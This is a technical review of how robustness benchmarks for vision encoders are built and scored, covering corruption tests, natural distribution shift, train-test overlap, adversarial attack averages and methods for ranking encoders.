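- It always lies between 0 and 1.
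- Allowing a wider range of edits never lowers it.
- It is 0 if the edits leave the embedding unchanged.
- It is 1 if the embeddings of the edited images point in directions that cancel out.
- Rotating all the embeddings together does not affect it.

Only DivergenceRadius has all five. Suppose three edited versions of an image have embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. The embeddings sum to zero, so the value should be 1. The lowest cosine similarity is −0.5, which gives a cosine measure of 0.75 and a Euclidean measure of 0.87, its square root. DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all three points, which is 1.

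The difference matters little in practice because the edits never spread the embeddings that widely. On ImageNet photographs under JPEG compression, the average DivergenceRadius was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, both with a ViT-L/14. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the higher average, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP.

Liu and colleagues tested four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders on nine image edits. Among the CLIP encoders, vision transformers were more stable than ResNets of similar size. The larger DINOv2 encoder was more stable than the smaller one, but larger CLIP encoders were generally less stable than smaller ones.

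The measures predicted fairly well which edits would lower a given system's accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared each edit's average spread with the resulting loss of accuracy, using a CLIP classifier and a DINOv2 encoder with a linear head. Over the nine edits, the correlations were between 0.89 and 0.94 on ImageNet and Food101, a set of food photographs. On ImageNet, though, defocus blur moved CLIP's embeddings most, while frosted-glass blur lowered its accuracy most, from 68.4% to 59.0%.

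These correlations compare edits within one system, so they don't show that an encoder with a smaller spread will be more accurate under corruption than another encoder. Even when all embeddings are scaled to length 1, one encoder may place its classes closer together than another, so a smaller movement changes the label.

Optimising a measure of embedding stability can destroy accuracy, as an experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned CLIP to keep its embeddings steady under JPEG compression. Without a loss term that kept the embeddings close to CLIP's original ones, DivergenceRadius fell to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.16%, barely above random guessing among 1,000 classes. The encoder may have collapsed, or its embeddings may have drifted away from the text embeddings that CLIP uses to choose a label. When stability and closeness to the original embeddings had equal weight,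 DivergenceRadius was 0.06 and accuracy was 67.99%, almost the original level.

Embedding measures are therefore useful for finding troublesome edits when there are no labels, but ranking encoders still requires accuracy on a task. The accuracies are best quoted from the paper's tables. In the text, frost lowers DINOv2's accuracy on Food101 by 3.3 points, but in the table it falls by 9.1 points, from 94.1% to 85.0%.

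### Resizing, severity and sample size

The order of resizing and corrupting changes how hard the test is. Suppose a tester adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to every pixel of a 448 by 448 photograph, then shrinks it to 224 by 224 by averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels. The averaging halves the noise to 0.05. If the tester shrinks the photograph before adding the noise, the noise stays at 0.10. Shrinking also weakens blur, because a smear 8 pixels wide becomes 4 pixels wide.

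Enlarging a corrupted picture changes the corruption. The released ImageNet-C pictures are 224 pixels wide, but Siméoni and colleagues resized their test images to 448 pixels for encoders with 14-pixel patches and 512 for those with 16-pixel patches. If they started from the released pictures, resizing spread each noisy pixel over an area two or more pixels wide, which is a different test from adding noise at the final size. The released files also have light JPEG compression, which may be missing when researchers generate the corruptions during the test. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that researchers already use slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure, so small differences between papers' results may not reflect differences between the encoders.

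Results at a single severity can make an advantage look larger or smaller than it is. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, studied methods that speed up vision transformers by discarding or merging patches, and found that doing more of this in the later layers preserves accuracy better. The gain was 0.28 points on ordinary images and rose steadily with severity to 1.17 points at severity 5, the highest level. The abstract gives 1.17 as the ImageNet-C result, although it comes only from severity 5. An advantage can also shrink as severity rises. Under SLF on CIFAR-10, ACL leads DynACL by 2.65 points at severity 1 but only 0.27 at severity 5.

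Testers also save time by using a subset of the photographs, such as the 5,000 in RobustBench's example command for ImageNet. With all 15 corruption types and five severities, that produces 375,000 test images. Each photograph appears in 75 versions, and one that is hard to recognise in fog is often hard to recognise in snow, so the results are not independent. The standard error for an accuracy of 60% could therefore be close to the 0.7 points expected from 5,000 independent images, rather than the 0.08 points expected from 375,000. Comparing encoders on the same subset removes some of this noise, but confirming a lead of a few tenths of a point requires the full 50,000 photographs. A paper that uses a subset should publish its list of photographs so that others can test new encoders on them.

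## Testing on images from other sources

The sets used to test natural shift contain undamaged images, unlike ImageNet-C and LAION-C. The tester trains one linear head on ImageNet and runs it, without retraining, on several sets of images that show ImageNet classes. Comparisons of encoders commonly use five sets. Each differs from ImageNet in its own way, so a good score on one is only weak evidence that an encoder will do well on the others.

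### What each set changes

ImageNet-V2 is a set of new photographs collected by closely following the original ImageNet process. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy fell significantly on the new set, although the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, even though they had more opportunity to be tuned on the original test photographs. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of such tuning had inflated the old scores. The paper concludes that scores are highly sensitive to small details of how people select and clean the images. Accuracy can therefore drop by several points on another test set even when the style and subjects of the images stay the same.

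ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch show object classes from ImageNet in different styles. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. An encoder that relies on the colours and textures of real objects scores worse on both.

ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. The "A" stands for "adversarial", though the images are unaltered. Selecting images this way makes the scores hard to interpret. For example, two classifiers might each mislabel 200 of 1,000 photographs, with 120 photographs mislabeled by both. On a test set made of the first classifier's errors, the first would score 0% and the second 40%, although they are equally accurate on the full 1,000. ImageNet-A therefore disadvantages encoders whose mistakes resemble those of a ResNet-50, which may include self-supervised encoders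 with that architecture.

ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. A classifier that recognises a hammer partly by the workbench under it loses that clue. People took these photographs specially for the test, so they are less likely to be among the web images used to train an encoder.

### Scoring a head on fewer classes

ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover 200 each, and ObjectNet shares only 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet. A classification head trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs, so for the last three datasets the tester has to decide what to do with the outputs for classes that aren't in the test set.

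When a test set covers only some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the tester can ignore the head's outputs for the missing classes and pick the highest of the rest, or keep all 1,000 outputs and count any answer outside the set as an error. Suppose a set includes lions but not cheetahs, and for a drawing of a lion the two highest outputs are 5.0 for cheetah and 4.5 for lion. The first method gives the answer "lion", which counts as correct, while the second gives "cheetah", which counts as an error. In ObjectNet, one class can also correspond to several ImageNet classes, and the tester then has to accept any of them.

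*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares accuracies across several test sets using only the classes that appear in all of them. This is a good rule for measuring a drop in accuracy. DINOv3 scores 91.1% on ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons, and 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, probably because 200 classes offer fewer chances for confusion than 1,000. Testers should therefore compute the ImageNet accuracy on the same 200 classes. Siméoni and colleagues describe in an appendix how they trained and selected the heads, but not how they handled the classes missing from ImageNet-R.

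### DINOv3 and encoders trained with captions

Siméoni and colleagues tested the same nine frozen encoders on these sets as on ImageNet-C. The scores are accuracies in percent and are the same in the 2025 report and the 2026 journal version.

| Encoder | Captions in training | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | Yes | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3 | No | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
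| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 |
| Web-DINO | No | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| AIMv2 | Yes | 79.5 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Through other encoders | 80.2 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 |
| DINOv2 | No | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| Franca | No | 75.3 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 |

DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 10.0 points on ImageNet-R, 5.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, 5.2 on ImageNet-A and 12.6 on ObjectNet, but by only 1.9 on ImageNet-V2. Siméoni and colleagues present the gains on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet as gains over the strongest earlier self-supervised encoder, but on ObjectNet that encoder was Web-DINO, which DINOv3 beats by 9.3 points.

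DINOv3 does well against the encoders trained with captions, but PEcore beats it on all five sets, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. SigLIP 2 is slightly ahead of DINOv3 on three sets and behind on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. DINOv3 clearly beats AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP on all five. Some of the gaps are too small to matter. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs, so a difference of 0.2 points is 20 photographs.

The same paper lists three supervised classifiers trained on billions of labelled images, with scores copied from earlier work. Siméoni and colleagues note that these scores follow a slightly different protocol and are not directly comparable. They nevertheless write that PEcore and SigLIP 2 now beat the strongest supervised model, ViT-22B, on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. PEcore's leads of 5.2 and 5.9 points would probably remain if the protocols matched, but SigLIP 2's 0.8-point lead on ImageNet-A is too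 small to support the claim.

The encoders rank differently depending on the test set. DINOv2 beats Web-DINO on four of the five sets but loses on ObjectNet. EVA-CLIP beats DINOv2 on ImageNet-R but trails it on ImageNet-Sketch, even though both sets test changes of style. A comparison that reports only one set could easily be misleading.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate encoder usually does better on unfamiliar images too. From Franca to DINOv3, for example, ImageNet accuracy rises by 3.6 points and ImageNet-V2 accuracy by 6.1. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the accuracy on a shifted set beyond what standard accuracy predicts:

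effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − β(standard accuracy)

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

The function logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) converts an accuracy into the logarithm of its odds, and expit converts the result back to an accuracy. The tester finds w and b by fitting a straight line to the logit-transformed accuracies of many baseline models. A straight line fits these values better than it fits the raw percentages.

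Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −ln 2, which halves the odds of a correct answer. An encoder with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so the baseline predicts odds of 2 to 1 on the shifted set, or 66.7%. If the encoder scores 70%, its effective robustness is 3.3 points. A second encoder with 90% standard accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so the baseline predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. If it scores 80%, its effective robustness is −1.8 points. The second encoder ranks lower on this measure even though it gets more of the shifted images right, so someone choosing an encoder should also look at accuracy on the shifted set.

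Two encoders with equal standard accuracy can be compared without a baseline, because their predicted accuracy on a shifted test set is the same whatever w and b are. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP both score 87.9% on ImageNet, so the difference in their effective robustness is just the difference in their accuracy on each shifted test set. EVA-CLIP is 7.1 points higher on ImageNet-A and 3.1 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch.

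### When the baseline depends on the training data

The CLIP encoders' very high effective robustness was one of their main selling points. Shi and colleagues argue that much of it comes from the choice of baseline. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when standard accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on held-out YFCC images.

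The reversal happens because a model tends to score lower on a standard test set that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts low accuracy on the shifted set too, and the model easily exceeds that prediction.

The proposed correction uses one standard test set for each training source. With accuracies x and y on two such sets, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

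This method fits a plane instead of a line. Captioned image collections have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues made the second test set by matching captions with ImageNet class names. To fit the plane, they trained models on each source, on parts of each source and on mixtures of the two.

For models trained on ImageNet, on LAION or on both, the usual baseline explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, while the corrected one explained 98%. The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to zero, which is less surprising because they were among the models used to fit the plane. Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION were not used in the fit, and their average effective robustness still fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, although 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R alone.

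Self-supervised training may still help. SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with SimCLR's, kept an average of 3.19 points after the correction, compared with −1.34 for CLIP models that the same team trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion, because SimCLR's altered images change what the model trains on, and the gain varied a lot between test sets.

The correction is hard to apply to DINOv3 because it requires a standard test set that matches the training data, which come from a private pool of about 17 billion Instagram images. It also requires many comparison models, more than 100 in the LAION experiment. A tester without these should publish standard accuracy beside accuracy on each shifted set, and treat any figure for effective robustness as partly a measure of the training data. It is best to leave ImageNet-A out of the calculation, as Shi and colleagues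 do, because its images were chosen because one model misclassified them, and so don't follow the usual trend.

### Images the encoder may have seen

These sets count as unfamiliar because they differ from ImageNet, but they may resemble the training data of an encoder trained on web images. Web images include drawings and the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, and the training data may even include some of the test images.

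Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M and ImageNet's training set for near-duplicates of test images. They computed a CLIP embedding for every training and test image and counted a test image as duplicated if a training image's embedding lay within a small distance of its own. They found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The pattern was reversed for ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, of which 0.14% had near-duplicates in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set.

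If 3.1% of the test images are duplicates, memorising them can raise accuracy by at most 3.1 points. Training images that are similar to test images, but not duplicates, could raise it by more. CLIP labelled 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing like them, and up to 69% when it contained a copy. The similar images may not have caused the higher accuracy, because common objects are probably easier to recognise and also more likely to appear in the training data.

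To find out, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the similar images and retrained CLIP:

1. They started with about 200 million LAION images and added the ImageNet training set.
2. For each sketch in the test set, they found the most similar ImageNet training image.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one, 8.3 million in total.
4. They trained a new CLIP from scratch on what was left.

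Removing training images similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered a CLIP model's accuracy on that test set from 50.21% to 44.78%. The baseline fitted to ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% for a model with the same standard accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness was still about 31 points. Removing images similar to those in ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that set from 72.9% to 69.48%. Doing the same for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet made almost no difference.

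Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success on sketches. But the experiment doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen, because millions of less similar drawings may have stayed in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't try to remove every sketch, since it is unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug, for example, counts as one. The 31 points are also compatible with the objection from Shi and colleagues, because both results suggest that the breadth of the training data is the main cause.

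### What is known about the DINO family's data

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started with 1.2 billion web images and used a copy-detection system to remove near-duplicates, including those of test or validation images from any benchmark in the paper. Exact copies of the test images are thus unlikely to explain DINOv2's scores, though the training data could still contain other drawings.

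*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) points out that Siméoni and colleagues describe a similar way of selecting data for DINOv3 but don't report the same removal of test images. They may have removed the images without reporting it. The overlap between training and test images will remain unknown until somebody with access to the data checks. Any overlap could explain part of DINOv3's gain over DINOv2 on ImageNet-Sketch.

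Pre-training on test images could affect an encoder's score even if the images have no labels. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026), whose test photographs may overlap with DINOv3's data, correctly argues that any overlap could improve the embeddings of similar images but couldn't pass on their labels. However, the head learns the labels later. If pre-training on a test sketch of a violin moves its embedding closer to those of real violins, a head trained on labelled photographs is more likely to classify the sketch correctly.

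Both encoders also learned from data that their developers chose with benchmarks in mind. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues used images from ImageNet and other datasets as queries and typically retrieved the four most similar web images for each. DINOv3 also used retrieval, and a tenth of its training batches contained only ImageNet photographs. With 4,096 images per batch and a million training steps, that is about 320 passes through the ImageNet training set.

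*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025), which promotes a rival encoder, Pixio, calls this curation excessive and warns that it may make encoders fragile on future kinds of data. An experiment by Siméoni and colleagues offers limited support for this concern. They trained DINOv3's architecture on four selections of images, for a fifth of the usual number of steps.

| Selection of training images | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
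|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.8% | 70.3% |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| Retrieved for similarity to chosen datasets | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| DINOv3's mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% |

Compared with random selection, retrieval raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points but ObjectNet accuracy by only 0.4. Clustering, which doesn't target particular datasets, raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.0. So retrieval mainly improved performance on images like those in ImageNet. The retrieved set was also about a twelfth the size of the others, which may have limited its gains.

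Encoder developers could settle much of the uncertainty about overlap without releasing their data if they compared their training images with public test sets and published a list of the affected test images. Testers could then report accuracy with and without those images. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a training collection for models that process images and text, compares every training image with the images of 66 public test sets and flags those above a similarity threshold as possible overlaps.

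### Camera and processing traces

Even when no test image appears in the training data, the two sets can share faint pixel patterns that people don't notice, left by JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing or the camera itself. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear classifier can identify many of these processing and camera properties from the embeddings of frozen encoders, far more often than by chance.

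Traces of how an image was processed can change the class an encoder predicts. In one test, Stojnić and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours in the embedding space. They first processed each test photograph in the same way as the reference images of its own class, and processed the other classes differently. They then processed the photograph in the same way as the wrong classes, and differently from its own. An encoder unaffected by processing would score the same both times, but many encoders scored lower in the second case.

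They trace the problem to the training data, where certain subjects tend to come with certain cameras and settings. Football photographs, for example, are often taken at long focal lengths. To test this, they recompressed the ImageNet training set so that each class tended to have its own JPEG settings, and trained ResNet-50 classifiers on it. The stronger the link between class and settings, the more the classifiers relied on it. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs that had the same link. A test set from the same source as the training data can therefore make a classifier look better than it is, and part of the drop on another test set can come from different cameras or compression rather than unfamiliar objects.

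The size of this effect in ordinary benchmarks is unknown. In ImageNet, class and JPEG settings are only weakly linked (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), and weak links introduced artificially did not noticeably reduce standard accuracy.

DINO and DINOv2 are less sensitive to camera traces than encoders trained with labels or captions, but they are still affected. Two crops of one photograph share the same camera's traces, which help the encoder match them. DINOv2's training includes blur, colour changes and conversion to greyscale, which hide many of the traces. When Stojnić and colleagues added these alterations to the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, but only from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C. The gain on sketches may have little to do with cameras, since training on greyscale images also gives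 a classifier practice at recognising objects without colour.

Stojnić and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment, where they left the encoders frozen and added a linear layer trained to hide the JPEG settings. This improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch for many encoders, most of all for the sensitive ones trained with captions, but sometimes lowered it for DINOv2. Part of DINOv2's standing against caption-trained encoders in these tests may therefore come from its lower sensitivity. A tester can check for this effect by saving the ImageNet photographs and the shifted images at the same size and with the same JPEG settings, then scoring every encoder again. This can't undo earlier compression or remove the marks of the camera, but a large change in the order of the encoders would show that processing had influenced the original ranking.

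## Combining the scores into a ranking

A full set of tests gives each encoder dozens of scores. Ranking the encoders means deciding which scores to include and how much each one counts, and these decisions can change which encoder comes first. The comparison by Çağatan and colleagues illustrates this well because they published nearly every score behind their averages.

### Eight encoders on four tasks

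All eight encoders are ResNet-50s pre-trained on the ImageNet training set, seven without labels and one with labels. MoCo v3 and SimCLR are contrastive, BYOL and DINO use self-distillation, SwAV clusters images, and Barlow Twins and VICReg control the statistics of the embedding. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a linear head for ImageNet, others for a group of smaller classification datasets (the transfer task), a segmentation model for PASCAL VOC, and a person detector for the INRIA Person dataset.

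They ran 18 attacks that compute a new change for each image and 16 universal attacks on ImageNet and the transfer datasets. They ran seven attacks each on segmentation and detection. Each attacked score in the table is an average over all the attacks on that task. Classification scores are accuracies, segmentation scores are mIoU, and detection scores are mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the people with fewer false alarms.

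| Encoder | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked | Transfer, attacked | Segmentation, attacked | Detection, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 31.2 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 18.9 | 22.0 |
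| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 32.4 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 19.3 | 13.1 |

MoCo v3 ranks first on ImageNet and transfer, Barlow Twins and VICReg tie for first on segmentation, and DINO ranks first on detection. The eight encoders form 28 pairs. Of these, 7 change order between the ImageNet and transfer rankings, 12 between ImageNet and segmentation, and 14 between ImageNet and detection, the average for two random rankings.

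When encoders are frozen, the percentage of accuracy they lose under attack on ImageNet closely tracks the percentage they lose on transfer tasks. When Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders, the rank correlation between the two stayed at 0.88 for universal attacks but fell to 0.12 for attacks on individual images. With only eight encoders, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so 0.12 is no evidence of a relationship. An ImageNet test therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a fine-tuned encoder will resist attacks on individual images.

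### Why the averages are so high

Encoders without adversarial training usually score close to zero under a strong attack, as DINO and DINOv2 did in tests by Kowalczuk and colleagues. Here they average 32% to 41% on ImageNet, and the attack settings explain most of the difference. The *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) gives ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 and 1, without a unit, for PGD and for FGSM, its single-step relative. These almost certainly mean 0.25/255 and 1/255, because the encoders could hardly keep 42% accuracy under a budget as large as 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

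The averages also mix strong attacks with very weak ones. MoCo v3's accuracy is 0.8% under 40-step PGD with the larger budget and 0% under EADEN, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification instead of staying within a fixed budget. Its accuracy is 72.6% when the attacker may change only one pixel and 73.7% under TAP, which was designed to transfer between models. Of the 34 attacks, 7 reduce its accuracy to below 5% and 8 leave it above 60%.

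An average over strong and weak attacks has no clear meaning as a measure of security, because an attacker who has a strong attack doesn't use a weak one. It also partly measures standard accuracy, since the score under an attack that does almost nothing is essentially the accuracy on ordinary images. MoCo v3 beats Barlow Twins by 0.9 points on average over the 18 per-image attacks, and more than half of that lead comes from three attacks (one-pixel, TAP and SPSA) that barely lower either encoder's accuracy. On these three, MoCo v3 leads by about 3.3 points, almost exactly its lead without any attack.

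Ranking the encoders by 40-step PGD alone puts VICReg and Barlow Twins ahead of MoCo v3, which leads overall. All three keep 42.6% at the smaller budget, but at the larger one VICReg and Barlow Twins keep 1.2% and MoCo v3 keeps 0.8%. MoCo v3's overall lead comes mostly from the universal attacks, where it averages 47.8% and Barlow Twins averages 40.2%.

The other tasks have the same problem. DINO's first place in detection depends on one attack, BIM, which leaves DINO with a score of 54.9 and Barlow Twins with 44.9. Without BIM, Barlow Twins leads with an average of 18.0, ahead of MoCo v3 (17.1) and DINO (16.6). On COCO, a larger detection dataset, DINO is sixth even with BIM included.

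### Accuracy under attack or share of accuracy kept

Çağatan and colleagues mostly discuss the percentage of its original accuracy that each encoder loses under attack. On ImageNet, the supervised encoder ranks fifth of eight by accuracy under attack, ahead of DINO, SwAV and SimCLR, but seventh by percentage lost. SimCLR rises from last to fifth. It is less accurate under attack than the supervised encoder (32.1% against 34.5%), but it started with much lower accuracy, so it lost a smaller percentage (53% against 54.7%). DINO lost 54.6%, practically the same as the supervised encoder.

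*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports a similar case with medical images. ABMIL kept 30% of its original performance under PGD attack and ZACH-ViT kept 18%, but ABMIL's original performance was lower on most of the datasets.

Someone choosing an encoder for a product should look at attacked accuracy, because users are affected by the errors that remain, not by the share of accuracy the encoder keeps. That share is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method did more than raise accuracy in general. Like relative mCE, it should never be used alone, because a classifier that has learned nothing can get a perfect score.

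### Which of the study's claims hold up

In transfer, all seven self-supervised encoders are more robust than the supervised one, so the claim that they are generally more robust is fair there. On ImageNet, only four of the seven have higher accuracy under attack than the supervised encoder, so "consistently" in the paper's introduction is too strong. In segmentation, the supervised encoder ranks last on PASCAL VOC but third on the street scenes of Cityscapes.

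The supervised encoder ranks first in one published test, single-step FGSM with linear heads, apparently at the smaller budget. It scores 42.8% on CIFAR-10, ahead of SimCLR in second place with 37.9%, and also leads on CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning, it drops to last on CIFAR-10 with 62.3%, while SwAV rises from last with 19.4% to first with 79.9%. A single-step attack is weak evidence of robustness, particularly for the fine-tuned systems, but these changes in rank are a reason not to rank encoders for one use based on tests of another.

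Other studies conflict. *Adversarial robustness of self supervised learning features* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2025) also found contrastive features more resistant to attack than supervised ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for frozen encoders. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, 13 self-supervised models with linear heads kept an average of 10% of their accuracy, while matching supervised models kept 20%. In a different set of 25 pairs, where the self-supervised models were fully fine-tuned, they kept 24% and the supervised ones 16%. Fine-tuning therefore shrinks the advantage of self-supervised learning in one study but is necessary for it in the other. The two studies used different encoders and attacks, and nobody has yet run both sets of encoders through the same tests.

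MoCo v3's strength is specific to the ResNet-50. With the smaller budget and 40 steps of PGD, the ResNet-50 version of MoCo v3 keeps 42.6% and that of DINO 25.9%. With the larger ViT-B architecture, DINO keeps 57.9% and MoCo v3 45.1%. (PGD is a safer basis for this comparison than the universal attacks. One of those left every transformer at exactly 0.10%, the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer on 1,000 equally common classes, which may point to a fault in the attack code.)

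Çağatan and colleagues suggest that MoCo v3 is robust because of its momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the network, and its prediction head, a small extra network used in training. DINO's teacher is also a slowly updated copy, yet the ResNet-50 DINO ranks sixth on ImageNet. The evidence for the prediction head comes from comparing MoCo v2 with MoCo v3, which also differ in batch size. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of either component.

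The ImageNet results for Barlow Twins and VICReg need checking. On 16 of the 18 per-image attacks, the two encoders' accuracies are within 0.05 points of each other, although accuracy ranges from 0% to 70% across those attacks. Separately trained encoders would rarely agree so closely, so one set of weights may have been tested twice. Their detection scores are very different, which suggests that any mix-up was limited to ImageNet. Rerunning the attacks on both official weight files would show whether there was one.

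### Four ways to combine the tasks

The table applies three rules to the four attacked scores from the study. The mean gives each task equal weight. The worst-case rule uses each encoder's lowest score. The rank sum adds up each encoder's ranks across the tasks, so lower is better. Positions are in brackets.

| Encoder | Mean | Worst task | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 29.8 (1) | 18.5 (4) | 9 (1) |
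| Barlow Twins | 29.2 (2) | 20.5 (1) | 9.5 (2) |
| BYOL | 28.0 (3) | 17.3 (5) | 18 (4) |
| DINO | 27.7 (4) | 18.9 (3) | 19 (5) |
| VICReg | 27.3 (5) | 14.0 (7) | 14.5 (3) |
| SwAV | 26.2 (6) | 19.2 (2) | 22 (6) |
| Supervised | 25.1 (7) | 16.5 (6) | 26 (7=) |
| SimCLR | 24.4 (8) | 13.1 (8) | 26 (7=) |

**The mean** is the usual choice, and Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) note in *Vote'n'Rank* that benchmarks generally use it without stating the principle behind it. Here the mean treats a point of accuracy, a point of mIoU and a point of detection precision as equally valuable, which is hard to defend. It also counts classification twice, because ImageNet and transfer are separate columns. Averaging those two columns first, then taking the mean over classification, segmentation and detection, moves Barlow Twins ahead of MoCo v3, by 26.5 to 26.3.

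Ranking by **the worst case**, meaning each encoder's lowest score, is right for several attacks on one system with the same budget, since the attacker can choose among them. It is less convincing across tasks. Every encoder's lowest score here is in segmentation or detection, so classification scores don't affect the ranking, and SwAV comes second despite being seventh on both classification tasks.

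The rank sum avoids adding scores in different units, but it discards the size of the gaps between encoders. On segmentation, SimCLR, SwAV, BYOL and DINO are within 0.4 points of one another and still get ranks 4 to 7. The supervised encoder is another 2.4 points behind and gets rank 8, so its gap to DINO counts as one rank, the same as the much smaller gap between DINO and BYOL.

**The Pareto front** is a fourth option that needs no weights. It contains every encoder that no other encoder matches or beats on all the tasks. MoCo v3 beats BYOL, SimCLR and the supervised encoder on all four tasks, and Barlow Twins beats SwAV on all four. That leaves MoCo v3, Barlow Twins, VICReg and DINO on the front. This is the safest summary of the table because it holds for anyone who prefers higher scores, however they weight the tasks. But it ties four of the eight encoders for first place, and the front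 tends to grow as testers add tasks.

Hesse and colleagues use standardised scores instead. For each quality they measure, they subtract the average over a large set of models from a model's score and divide by the standard deviation, then take a weighted mean. Unlike ranks, these scores preserve the size of the gaps between models. The averages and standard deviations are fixed in advance, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. When they recalculated the averages and standard deviations from random samples of 100 of their 326 models, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

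Standardising can exaggerate tiny differences between encoders without adversarial training. If nearly all of them score between 0.00% and 0.05% at 8/255, the standard deviation might be only 0.02 percentage points, so an encoder could gain one standard deviation by classifying two more images correctly out of 10,000.

### How a weak entrant can reverse two others

In this invented example, encoders A and B take five tests, and someone then adds a much weaker encoder, C.

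| Encoder | Scores on the five tests | Mean | Rank sum without C | Rank sum with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 60, 50, 50, 50 | 54.0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 50, 50, 55, 55, 55 | 53.0 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 52, 52, 10, 10, 10 | 26.8 | | 13 |

Without C, B wins because it comes first on three tests. When C is added, it places between A and B on the first two tests, so B drops one rank on each while A's ranks stay the same. A now wins, even though A's and B's scores have not changed and C ranks below both overall.

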